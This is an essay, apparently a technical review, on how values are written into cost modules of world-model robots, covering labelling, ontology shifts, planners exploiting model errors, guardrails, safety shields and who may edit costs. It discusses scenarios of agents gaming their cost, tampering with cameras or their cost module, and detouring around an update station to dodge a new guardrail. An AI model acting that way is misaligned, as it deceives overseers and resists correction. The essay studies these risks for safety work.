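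Byrnes cautions that the ward looks nothing like the training recordings, so the network might score it quite differently, and that a high score would not prove that the AI would set out to build such a ward. He still thinks some failure of this general kind is likely. The example does not show how hard a planner would search for one, but it does show that careful labelling is not enough. The labellers could answer all five questions correctly, and the network could predict their answers perfectly, without the score measuring kindness.

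Byrnes also objects to leaving this work until the rest of the architecture is finished. Researchers might then know, and perhaps have published, how to build capable machines that do not care about people before anyone knows how to build ones that do. This is an argument against postponing the research, which is different from postponing the choice of values. A hospital can wait to decide how much pain relief should count against keeping patients alert, but its decision will be of no use if nobody knows how to write a term for either. Byrnes does allow that a solution probably exists, since some mechanism in human brains makes most people care about others at least some of the time.

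### Watching the balance between terms

In his reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov proposes adding a module, the Altruism Controller, to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. The module tracks how much the social and self-interested terms contribute to each plan. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. A robot that opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife is mostly following practical terms, while its plan for the whole day should depend mainly on whether people will be happy in the evening. If self-interest plays an unusually large part in a plan, or if the situation is completely new, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor.

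This could catch a robot that neglects people to charge its battery. It would be much less useful against the drugged ward, because that plan scores well almost entirely on the social terms and so would look exceptionally altruistic. The check for new situations might stop it, but the agent would then plan again with the same social terms.

Leventov also suggests components of the critic that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, psychology, epistemology and other disciplines. These would be cost heads for concepts even more abstract than joy. He doubts whether a network can learn whole disciplines from examples, and he points out that people disagree about them. A commenter supposed that only one person, Alice, has a say, to remove the disagreement, but still had no idea what code to write.

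Leventov also suggests giving AI systems direct access to measurements from people's brains. Pain could then be measured more directly, much as battery level is, because a cost head could learn from an instrument instead of a labeller's impression. This would not solve the problem of the drugged ward, where the instruments might well show that everybody feels wonderful. Leventov is unsure whether such access would be a good idea. He says the whole scheme might work, given "an enormous amount of novel science", and admits that the Altruism Controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it.

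### What exactly to label

Byrnes's reconstruction feeds video frames to the score model, but a commenter on his post pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent variables. An encoder trained on a lot of video may already group scenes by what is happening in them, so a cost head might work better on scenes unlike its examples. Byrnes accepted that unfamiliar scenes could become less of a problem, but thought labelling could become much harder. A latent state may reflect how the AI is thinking about a scene. If somebody feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right score could depend on which of these the AI is considering.

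Labellers can avoid part of this difficulty by scoring the recording and letting the fitting procedure handle the numbers, as with the drawers and lights. This works well if the same recording always produces the same latent state. But in LeCun's design, the configurator can change what the perception module extracts for each task. A recording of a distressed patient could then produce one latent state while the robot is nursing and another while it is delivering linen, and engineers would have to fit and test the cost head on both.

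Another commenter suggested training a model to predict text and video, then asking it to rate how a person would feel. Byrnes replied that a pure video predictor can only predict what the next frame might be. Someone then proposed extracting the predictor's internal features and training a classifier on a modest number of videos paired with human feelings. Byrnes noted that this is essentially his own reconstruction with a better starting point. The prediction training means people need to supply fewer labels, but they still have to supply some.

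### When the encoder keeps learning

LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, but the encoder that supplies its input may keep learning. In the same discussion, Byrnes asked how this was supposed to work. If the encoder changes, the fixed cost head receives numbers that no longer represent what they did when engineers fitted the head.

Suppose the delivery robot's latent state consists of only two numbers, which stand for closeness to a person and the brightness of the corridor. The cost is the time in seconds plus 6 times the first number. Route A passes a person in a dim corridor and route B runs through a bright, empty one. Then further training of the encoder happens to swap the two numbers:

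| | Latent state for A | Cost of A | Latent state for B | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | (1, 0) | 10 + 6 = 16 | (0, 1) | 14 + 0 = 14 |
| After the swap | (0, 1) | 10 + 0 = 10 | (1, 0) | 14 + 6 = 20 |

The robot goes back to brushing past people, because its guardrail now penalises bright corridors.

The JEPA prediction error does not discourage such a change. If the encoder and the predictor both swap the numbers, the predictions are as accurate as before. The same is true of any rotation R of the latent space, since

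‖Rs − Rŝ‖² = ‖s − ŝ‖²

A real encoder would probably drift gradually, and a small drift might do little harm. But the obvious checks would not reveal a large drift, because the world model would still predict well and the cost module would be unchanged.

One repair is to keep the labelled images, run them through the new encoder and fit the cost head again. This takes little compute, but it means regularly changing the module that LeCun wants to protect from all modification. The new head may also differ from the old one in situations the labelled images do not cover. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Leventov suggested slowing down the learning instead, so that the critic, the tools for inspecting the model and people's understanding could keep up. He thought the upper levels of the world model might have to stay much the same for five years at a time.

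Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, froze the encoder and the cost head and let only the predictor learn. They trained a separate copy of LeWorldModel for each of four simulated tasks and fitted a small head to scores from the simulator. Then they changed the physics, for example by making a command move the agent in a rotated direction or take effect late. The agent practised for 500 episodes without rewards or goal images. It compared its predictions with the encoded images of what happened and used the differences to correct the predictor.

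Over eight such changes in physics, the prediction error fell by 83 per cent on average. The planner's best score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is the highest of ten evaluations, so it overstates the method's typical performance, but the average over the whole period also rose, to 0.571. The frozen head gave each state the same value as before, so the improvement must have come from better predictions.

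Someone who wants to choose values late can therefore finish the encoder, fit the cost head, and then let only the predictor keep learning. With this order, the robot can learn that a floor has become slippery but cannot learn to recognise anything its encoder does not already represent. Zhang and colleagues say the method is not designed for changes in appearance or reward. They also tested only one lasting change at a time and did not check whether the model forgot the original physics.

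### Translating an old cost for a new model

Engineers will eventually want a better encoder. De Blanc (2011) described the general problem this creates in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects that make up its model of the world, and designers may define its goal in terms of them. If the agent adopts a new ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined, in which case the agent cannot plan towards it until someone or something redefines it in the new terms.

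De Blanc's approach starts from how actions change the probabilities of different states in the old model and in the new one. It uses this information to construct a mapping φ from new states to old ones. If U is the old utility function, which plays the role of a cost with the sign reversed, the new one is

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

For the delivery robot, φ would swap the two numbers back, and both routes would regain their old costs.

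A new model that makes finer distinctions is harder to deal with. Suppose the old encoder had a single state for a patient who lies still with closed eyes, and the new one distinguishes sleep from sedation. The mapping sends both new states to the old one, so the translated cost treats them alike, even though the engineers may have adopted the new encoder to tell them apart. To value sleep and sedation differently, somebody has to make a new decision, which nobody could have built into the old cost. This is a good reason to write at least part of the cost late, when the model can already draw the distinctions that matter.

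### What people care about and what they can label

A better encoder does not remove the limits of the labels. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by asking him to rank pictures of possible worlds. If one world contains a genocide in an obscure country and the pictures don't draw attention to it, he will probably rank that world about the same as one without a genocide, although he would strongly prefer the world without it.

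Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of humans' latent variables. He uses "latent" for things people believe in without observing them directly. For example, someone who wants a patient to be free of pain cares about the pain but observes only a grimace. A latent state in a JEPA, by contrast, is a set of learned features. The AI's world model may have no variable that matches the person's idea of pain, and even if it does, the designers still have to find it among the others.

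Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss a system much like LeCun's in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras will be tampered with, and the problem is to extract it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It calls this closely related to ontology identification, which means finding the parts of the AI's model that correspond to human concepts.

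For a cost head, the difficulty is that two different functions can fit the labels equally well:

- g₁ measures whether the person is in pain.
- g₂ measures whether somebody watching the recording would say so.

If the labellers are right about every example, g₁ and g₂ agree on the whole training set. But a plan that turns the camera to the wall while somebody is suffering has a high cost under g₁ and a low one under g₂. Under g₂, hiding the pain is therefore as good as relieving it.

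Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot depend directly on the sunshine. They want the AI to report its own best guess, but an AI that gives whatever answer people would judge to be true can earn the same feedback during training as one that does this.

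The researchers prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. More careful labelling of the same kind therefore cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem does not show that an honest agent is unlikely, and it does not rule out methods that also examine the agent's internal workings.

A cost head is arguably such a method, since it takes the world model's internal state as input. Pain may be simpler to compute from that state than a labeller's opinion of it, in which case a small network might learn g₁ first. But engineers still choose between heads by comparing their outputs with labels, so that outcome is only a reasonable hope.

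Examples in which g₁ and g₂ disagree would be more useful than a larger number of ordinary ones. In the hot wax experiment, the infrared camera supplied overheating labels that did not depend on anyone's impression of the colour images. For pain, labels could come from patients who looked calm but later reported that they had been suffering. These labels would count against g₂, but they would also fit a cost head that measured what patients will later report. A drug that erases memories would lower that cost as effectively as one that relieves pain.

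### Costs written in words

Designers could avoid much of this labelling by stating the cost in ordinary language and using an existing model to rate the predicted outcomes. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) reports that robotics researchers often pair a world model that predicts video with a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input, and use its ratings of the videos as the reward. A hospital could ask such a model "Is the patient well cared for?" and change the wording at any time.

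A judge of this kind would probably do far better than the five questions on the drugged ward. People have written a lot about consent, addiction and medicine, and a model trained on these texts could rate the ward as terrible even if nobody at the hospital had thought of the case. The model's concepts also come from human writing, so they are easier to refer to than the unnamed features of a JEPA.

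The judge is awkward to use with a JEPA, though, because a JEPA predicts latent states rather than video. The engineers would have to add a decoder that turns the predicted states back into pictures or text. If the encoder has dropped a detail, such as the exact expression on a patient's face, the decoder has to fill it in, and the rating may depend on what it fills in. Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder to illustrate their model's predictions but did not use it for planning.

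Speed is another obstacle. V-JEPA 2-AC compared 8,000 candidate actions before every move. If a judge rated the outcomes one at a time and took one second for each, a single move would take more than two hours. The engineers could run many ratings in parallel, or collect ratings in advance and fit a cost head to them. The cost head would make the planner fast again, but its labels would come from a language model and include that model's mistakes.

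The judge also brings back much of what LeCun wanted to avoid. Byrnes points out that nobody could expect a chatbot to answer questions if its developers had not fine-tuned it, so a judge that reliably answers questions about care would be a product of fine-tuning. The hospital would choose the words "well cared for", but the judge's training would determine whether they applied to a patient who was comfortable but had never agreed to the treatment. The judge's medical knowledge and its standards for treating patients would be in the same weights, as in the language models LeCun criticises.

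The design would still keep the judge separate from the world model, so engineers could test the judge by itself on thousands of cases, compare judges from different developers and replace one without retraining the world model. A company that postponed its choice of cost until 2030 could use the best judge available then, but it could not easily choose values independent of the judge's training, and it might not know what that training had included. Leventov later went further and proposed training an H-JEPA agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. The agent would then get its values from the language model, whose developers would have made many of the choices that LeCun's architecture appeared to leave open.

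## What happens when a planner minimises an imperfect cost

A hospital might fit a cost head to nurses' ratings or use a language model as a judge. Either way, its engineers will probably test the scores on recorded scenes before a robot acts on them. Getting the scores right on average in this test does not ensure that the robot will choose good plans, because the scenes show people doing their ordinary work, while a planner compares thousands of possible plans and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. An error that makes a bad plan look good also makes the robot more likely to choose it.

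### How search magnifies errors

Suppose many plans are equally good, and each plan's score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A plan picked at random has the right score on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest score. That score is too low by about 2.5σ on average with 100 plans, and by about 3.9σ with 10,000. If σ is 2 seconds, the delivery robot's best-looking plan out of 10,000 will take, on average, nearly 8 seconds longer than predicted.

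Real candidates resemble each other and share some of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller. It also does no harm in this example, since any other plan would have been just as slow. Suppose instead that the plans' true costs vary too, with standard deviation τ. The share of a plan's apparent advantage that is real is then, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is twice σ, 80 per cent of the advantage is real, and if they are equal, half is. A planner usually narrows its search to plans that are fairly good and similar. This reduces τ but may leave σ unchanged, so the choice among the last few candidates depends increasingly on errors.

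Extra search still doesn't make the chosen plan worse when errors are normal and of equal size, but it can when a few plans have enormous errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 takes the delivery robot through a closed glass door. The world model treats the door as an open passage and predicts a time of 5 seconds, less than for any real route. A planner that tries 10 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one of these, while a planner that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one and will choose it.

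### The planner as an adversary

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with 99 per cent probability. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and usually an attacker makes it on purpose. Byrnes argues that an AI with LeCun's architecture would produce adversarial examples for its own cost module just by looking for good plans. He describes two problems that arise when a network judges situations unlike its training examples.

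Byrnes's first concern is the fixed cost. His Prosociality Score Model is trained on people's scores for ordinary video frames, but the AI may later encounter or create very different scenes. He imagines an AI that gets a good score from watching films of happy people and starts to make its own. While editing, it discovers that certain changes in texture raise the score enormously, so it plays the result on a loop.

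His second problem is that the critic learned from past costs but has to predict the cost of plans that nobody has tried. An AI that can invent new technology has a vast range of plans to choose from, and its search will tend to find plans whose cost the critic greatly underestimates. The AI would rate such a plan as an excellent solution, even though people would say it exploits the critic's mistake.

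Byrnes relates the first problem to outer alignment (whether the cost reflects what the designers intended) and the second to inner alignment (whether a plan's appeal to the AI reflects the cost it will actually incur). Making the intrinsic cost immutable does not help with the first problem, because a plan that exploits a flaw in a frozen network will work every time.

One possible remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this may help, but the simplest versions would also stop the AI from learning new things or doing research. Leventov, in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, replies that the people who build advanced AI already fall for clever-looking plans of this kind. He suggests relying more on scientific theories, including theories of psychology and ethics, and less on intuitive guesses. That could expose some of the critic's mistakes, but the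 planner would then favour plans that the theories are wrong about.

### Plans that work only in the world model

Planners also exploit errors in the world model's predictions, and Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested published world models, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, on planning tasks, most of which gave the goal as a picture. In one task, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, the same kind of repeated sampling as in V-JEPA 2-AC, and samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Normally the agent would carry out only the final plan, but the team ran the plan from every round in a simulator.

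After 11 rounds, 56 per cent of the plans made with DINO-WM reached the goal. The share dropped to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52 per cent of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

The team traced this to a fault in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The world model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The planner therefore chose actions that were too large. The model's error on ordinary test data looked normal and did not reveal the fault. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39 to 82 per cent.

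The team found similar failures in other tasks, so faulty labels do not fully explain the problem. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. This failure rate depended on the planner as well as the model. On the two-room task with a third world model, JEPA-WM, it was 14 per cent for the cross-entropy method and 32 per cent for MPPI, another common planner.

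Tian and colleagues tried several ways of telling failing plans from successful ones by their predicted states, including how far those states were from the training data. None scored above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner had selected all the plans because they were predicted to end near the goal, so even the failing ones had ordinary-looking predicted endings. A penalty for unfamiliar predictions would miss many of the failing plans.

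Their remedy uses information that the cost leaves out. They trained a small network to estimate the sum of the actions between two successive latent states. If the estimate for a plan's predicted states does not match the plan's actions, the plan gets a penalty. This raised success in the two-room task from 39 to 76 per cent without retraining the world model and with almost no extra planning time. But it brought no significant gain for planners that already worked well, and in one block-pushing task success was lower with the check, at 52 per cent instead of 67.

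Frequent replanning also helps. In the two-room task, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. The agent succeeded in 88 per cent of cases by its second plan, almost the same as with the check. A robot that drops a cube can replan and try again, but replanning may come too late if it has given a patient the wrong drug.

### Training the model for the planner

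LeCun prefers planners that use gradients. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, a paper of which LeCun is a co-author, found that such planners are particularly good at exploiting a model's errors. The team measured the difference

Δ = (actual distance from the goal) − (predicted distance from the goal)

In a simulated maze, the predicted distance fell as the gradient-based planner optimised its plan, but the actual distance did not, so Δ grew. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap. Tian and colleagues also found that this method lost none of the problems it had solved in a maze with DINO-WM, but lost half of them in the two-room task. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence that a planner will do well on another.

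The team tried two remedies. The first was to carry out the planner's own plans in a simulator, add what really happened to the training data and train the world model further. The second, adversarial training, needs no simulator. For every recorded step, the researchers calculated which small changes to the latent state s and the action a would most increase the prediction error, and trained the model to predict the recorded next state s′ in spite of them. In symbols, training looks for the model that minimises the average of

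max over small δ and ε of ‖Pred(s + δ, a + ε) − s′‖²

The table shows the success rates, all with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner | With simulator data | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Two rooms | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

The additional data helped in only one task, which is surprising because they came from the situations that had misled the planner. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not solve the problem. Adversarial training makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions change, which removes many of the false low points where the planner used to get stuck. The improved planner also needed about a tenth of the time, but the team has not yet tried it on a real robot.

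This helps anyone who wants to choose values late. Adversarial training uses only states and actions, so engineers could do it before anyone has written a cost. The small network that Tian and colleagues added can also be trained without a cost, although they chose the weight of its penalty separately for each task.

Neither remedy corrects a faulty cost. Engineers could train a cost head adversarially too, by assuming that a tiny change to a scene doesn't change its label. That would probably stop the trick with the film textures, but it would not deal with the drugged ward, which is far from any labelled scene.

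### Outbidding a guardrail

Designers add guardrails to keep some plans off limits even if the rest of the cost favours them. A guardrail that is just one term in a sum doesn't do this reliably. With a penalty of 6 for a close pass, the delivery robot chooses route B, because its total cost is 14 and route A's is 16. If somebody doubles the weight on time because deliveries are late, the total for A becomes 2 × 10 + 6 = 26 and the total for B becomes 2 × 14 = 28. The robot goes back to passing people closely, although the penalty is still 6 and all the predictions are correct.

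The same thing can happen without any change to the weights. If a queue at the lift makes B take 17 seconds, A has the lower cost, at 16.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay written soon after LeCun's paper appeared, describes the configurator's control over the cost as the only way people can change the agent's motivations. Fixing the guardrails' weights would not protect them if the configurator could still change the other weights, because only the ratio between them matters. Doubling every other weight has the same effect as halving the guardrails' weights.

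Time savings would outweigh a much larger penalty less often, but with a penalty of 1,000, the robot would accept a detour of more than a quarter of an hour to avoid one close pass. If the cost weights risks by their probability, even a 1 per cent chance of a close pass adds 10, as much as the whole trip along A, so small errors in estimating that chance would largely determine which route the robot chose.

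Under a hard constraint against close passes, the robot chooses B whatever the weight on time. If there are people on every route, no plan is acceptable, so the designers must decide in advance what the robot does in that case. If they chose waiting, a robot bringing a defibrillator would wait too, unless they had made an exception. So a constraint is also a choice of values, and mistakes in it have worse consequences than mistakes in a penalty.

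### What a constraint can limit

A planner rarely knows for certain what will happen, so a rule against harm has to specify which risks are acceptable. Suppose a robot completes 99 out of 100 trips without touching anyone, and on the remaining trip it hits somebody and causes 50 units of harm. Four common kinds of constraint treat this robot differently:

| Constraint | Example of a rule | Result for this robot |
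|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average harm per trip is at most 1 | 0.5, so it passes |
| Chance | At most 0.1% of trips cause more than 10 units | 1%, so it fails |
| Tail risk | The worst 1% of trips average at most 10 units | 50, so it fails |
| Reachability | The robot never enters a state from which it might be unable to avoid contact | It fails |

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses the first kind. Its weakness is that a system can meet the limit by "balancing rare, catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs" (*SteinGate*, 2026). *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports that, in simulated navigation tasks with an average cost limit of 25, one trained policy had an average cost of 19 across all runs but 139 across the worst tenth. No policy in that comparison kept its worst runs within the limit.

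A chance constraint limits how often the harm on a single trip exceeds a threshold. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that this is harder to learn than an average, because whether a policy is acceptable depends on rare events. A chance constraint also doesn't take into account how bad those events are. If the rule allowed harm above 10 units on 2 per cent of trips, the robot would pass even if its one accident caused 5,000 units of harm.

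Tail-risk constraints do account for the size of the worst accidents. The usual measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) reports that engineers can make an existing planner sensitive to this kind of risk "through a change in the cost definition alone". They can therefore decide late how cautious a robot should be. However, the method applies CVaR to each step separately, so it can underestimate the risk of a whole trip when one bad step tends to lead to another.

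Reachability methods identify the states from which a system can still stay safe whatever disturbances occur. The filters in the AnySafe and hot-wax experiments used learned estimates of these states. An exact calculation can give strong guarantees, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that such methods may scale poorly when a state has many dimensions, as a latent state does.

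All four depend on the cost measuring the right thing and on the predictions being good enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a planner can find no violations in its model and still be unsafe if the model leaves out the relevant event. A planner with a hard constraint would still send the robot through the glass door, because the predicted trip doesn't violate the constraint.

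### Parking a trailer with error margins

A designer can allow for wrong predictions by measuring how large their errors usually are and leaving a margin. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, did this for simulated vehicles that have to park without hitting anything, leaving the permitted area or, in the case of a tractor with a trailer, jackknifing. The system sees the car park from above through a camera. It uses LeWorldModel, which the team trained on recorded driving without safety labels and then froze. It works like this:

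1. A small added network translates the predicted latent states into physical quantities, namely where the vehicle will be and which way it will point. It learned from recordings with known positions.
2. A second added network marks the areas in the current image that the vehicle must not touch. Its training penalised missed obstacles more heavily than false alarms.
3. The planner surrounds each predicted position with a margin of error, which is generally wider for predictions further ahead.
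4. The shield checks whether the vehicle could drive the first step of a plan and then stop safely, then the first two steps, and so on. It keeps the longest part that passes, followed by the stop. If even the first step fails, the vehicle stops.
5. The planner combines the candidates that have passed into a weighted average, giving those with a lower task cost more influence. It repeats this several times and checks the final average again.

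The last check is needed because the average of several safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may lead straight into it.

The team set the margins with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They took 1,000 recorded trajectories not used in training and found the largest prediction error in each, after scaling the errors so that short and long forecasts were comparable. They used the 951st smallest of these 1,000 errors to set the width of the margins. If the next trajectory comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the chance that it leaves its margins at any point is at most 5 per cent. A trailer needs wide margins because a small error in the hitch angle changes which areas it might sweep over.

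Each setting had 96 parking problems. These are the success rates for the full system, for two versions with parts removed, and for a rival that predicts the vehicle's clearance from obstacles and adds a large penalty when this is negative:

| System | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car, realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without error margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
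| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Predicted clearance with a penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full system had no violations in 288 trials, though this is compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent. The system with the penalty broke a rule in 36.5, 41.7 and 12.5 per cent of trials. The penalty was large, so these failures probably resulted less from other costs outweighing it than from plans whose predicted clearance was wrong. Without the shield, the tractor and trailer had an accident in 34.4 per cent of trials.

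### What the guarantee assumes

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues prove that a plan which passes all the checks meets the physical constraints with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The vehicle starts in a state from which it can stop safely.
- The map of forbidden areas does not miss anything, because the margins cover only errors in predicting the vehicle's own motion.
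- Obstacles stay where they are while the vehicle carries out the plan.
- The vehicle carries out the whole plan without replanning. In the tests, it replanned every 0.2 seconds.
- The chosen plan is statistically like the trajectories that set the margins.

The guarantee also holds only at the end of each 0.2-second step. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle can move 30 centimetres during a step.

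The planner's search casts doubt on the last assumption on the list. The 1,000 trajectories came from experts and other controllers, while the planner considers 192 candidates in each of seven rounds for the ordinary car. Even if those 1,344 candidates resembled the recordings, about 67 could be expected to leave their margins. The planner might favour these if candidates that leave their margins also tend to look quick. Wang and colleagues make the general point that uncertainty estimates can be right on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects. The team acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover all candidates at once. The absence of accidents suggests that the effect was small in these tests, which covered only parking.

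These assumptions are much easier to meet for collisions than for social values. Engineers can use a simulator or a measuring tape to find where a car really was, so they can state the error of a prediction in centimetres. They could apply the same statistics to a cost head for pain, but the error margin would cover only errors in predicting a nurse's pain rating, which may itself be wrong.

The shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. A parking car can stop, but a robot halfway through lifting a patient cannot safely stop or let go. In the wax experiment, leaving the pan where it was would have caused the overheating. When the shield is meant to enforce honesty, it is hard to think of any fallback that is always safe. If a visitor asks a robot receptionist whether the building is on fire, silence may mislead him as badly as a lie.

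And unlike parked cars, people react to what the robot does. A patient who learns that complaints bring unwelcome treatment may stop complaining, which changes the relation between what the robot observes and how the patient feels.

However, many guardrails for robots concern force, speed or distance, and the approach could work well for those and allow some choices to be left until late. An engineer who wanted to close off another part of the car park could mark it on the map without retraining the world model or the motion predictor. But a rule about noise would need a new network to predict noise, microphone recordings and new error margins.

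### Testing a new cost against the planner

Each new cost changes which plans look best, and so which errors affect the planner's choice. For example, a wrong prediction about the back corridor starts to matter only when a new cost makes that route attractive. Engineers have to run the planner with the new cost and observe what it does, because testing the cost on recorded scenes or the world model on recorded trips can't rule out such surprises.

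LeCun's design makes the planner's predictions available before the robot acts, and *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggests checking them for catastrophic states. This would catch a plan whose predicted states include an accident, if people or programs can interpret those states. But in the two-room task, the plans that failed had good predicted endings, so the check would have passed them. The essay expects most safety problems to come from interactions between the parts, so it recommends extensive testing after training, in simulations and by people who try to make the system fail.

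Engineers could start with the procedure of Tian and colleagues. They would give the planner about 50 problems, carry out the plans it produces after different amounts of search, and count how often a later plan fails where an earlier one succeeded. The test needs a place where failure is harmless and a way to judge success that doesn't rely on the cost being tested. Both are easy to arrange for a robot that moves cubes. To test a new cost that describes good care, the engineers would need either simulated patients, who might differ from real ones in the respects that matter, or real patients, on whom they cannot try out bad plans.

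They would also have to repeat the test when the planner changed, even if the cost stayed the same. In the two-room task, a faster computer that allowed 60 rounds of search instead of 11 would have halved the success rate. So the hospital cannot start using a new cost right away. If it leaves writing the cost until the rest of the robot is ready, most of this testing can only begin then.

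## How long the cost can still be changed

Tests and everyday use will probably reveal faults in a cost that looked right at first. Correcting them means changing the cost module, but LeCun's 2022 paper rules out changes to its most basic part, the intrinsic cost. This must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", he writes, to keep the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting in a bad direction. LeCun's *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), slides from a September seminar, also calls guardrails immutable. His *World Models* (2026), slides from an April lecture at Brown University, says only that guardrails "implement safety constraints". He may have changed his mind or just shortened the slide.

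Anyone who hopes to correct values later needs the guardrails to stay open, while LeCun wants them closed because an open guardrail protects nobody.

### Who is locked out

The ban on learning is easy to defend. A cost can fall because the robot does something better or because the cost module gives the same behaviour a lower number. If training could adjust the module to lower the cost, the quickest solution would be to make it return 0 for everything, and making deliveries would then no longer lower the delivery robot's cost.

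The ban on external modification is harder to defend because it stops the robot's makers as well as vandals and thieves. Suppose a hospital robot has a guardrail against touching anyone who has not consented. In its second week, the staff find that it has left an unconscious man on the floor because he could not consent. If nobody can change the guardrail, they must accept this behavior or stop using the robot. If anyone can change it, the staff can add an exception within the hour, but a visitor who thinks his father should be made to take his pills can also remove the guardrail altogether.

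A wrong guardrail that nobody can change does the same harm in every copy of the robot for as long as the robots are in use. If the maker discovers the fault three months after selling 1,000 robots built to last ten years, each has 117 months of service left. A recall that reaches 90 per cent of them leaves 100 robots with the old guardrail. The fault is predictable, though, so staff can learn to check the floor themselves. A guardrail that anyone can edit is less predictable, because it may work perfectly for years and then fail in whatever way the last person to edit it chose.

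Leventov, who proposed the Altruism Controller, suggested a milder reading of LeCun's rule in the discussion under Byrnes's post. He takes "immutable" to mean that the module learns very slowly, as engineers release new versions, and only "with governance and caution". Under this reading, nobody edits the cost of a running robot, but the maker can put a corrected guardrail into the next version and copy the existing world model into it. Phones and cars already restrict updates in a similar way, by rejecting software that lacks the maker's cryptographic signature. This would suit the hospital fairly well, but it would also give whoever holds the signing key control over the values of every robot the company has sold.

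Task objectives can still be changed in any case. LeCun told Manyika that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss" and tell them what to work on, much as a professor directs a PhD student (LeCun and Manyika). But sending the robot to another ward does not help the man on the floor, because the guardrail applies to every task. Designers therefore have to decide which of their values to make guardrails. A rule they are unsure about is a poor fit for the part nobody can change, but if they make it part of the task, anyone who assigns tasks can drop it.

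Closing the module also protects less than it seems to. The configurator can outweigh a fixed guardrail by raising the weights on other terms. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that an agent with access to its own hardware could wrap the module in another one that alters its output. Even without changing the hardware, it could avoid seeing what it has done. For example, a robot with a fixed cost for seeing patients in pain could keep that cost low by staying out of their rooms.

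### Guardrails in published models

LeCun is also a prominent advocate of open research, which makes it harder to keep guardrails closed. He credits open-source software with much of AI's progress and says that no small team working in secret will solve the remaining problems. But if a company publishes its robot's software, anyone who downloads it can delete the guardrails from their copy, even if the company seals the memory of the robots it sells.

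A separate cost module makes a system's values easier to change than a language model's, since people could replace the module and leave the world model as it was. The experiments with new goals suggest that the planner would often work with the replacement. Keeping the cost module secret and publishing only the world model would not prevent such changes, because users could write their own costs, so the choice of values would stay open to everyone.

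LeCun accepts that laboratories could become more selective about publishing research for reasons of safety or geopolitics, but he warns that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down".

### A robot that avoids its update

Restricting who can edit the cost does not solve one problem with editing a running agent, which is that the agent is still using the old cost to choose its actions when the edit arrives. Suppose the delivery robot minimises time and would normally take route A, which takes 10 seconds. A wireless station near the start of the route updates every robot that passes. Today's update adds the penalty of 6 for passing close to a person, so an updated robot will take route B and arrive after 14 seconds. The robot could also go round the station, out of its range, and then take route A. The detour adds 1 second, so it would arrive after 11.

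| Plan | Time | Score under the old cost | Score under the new cost |
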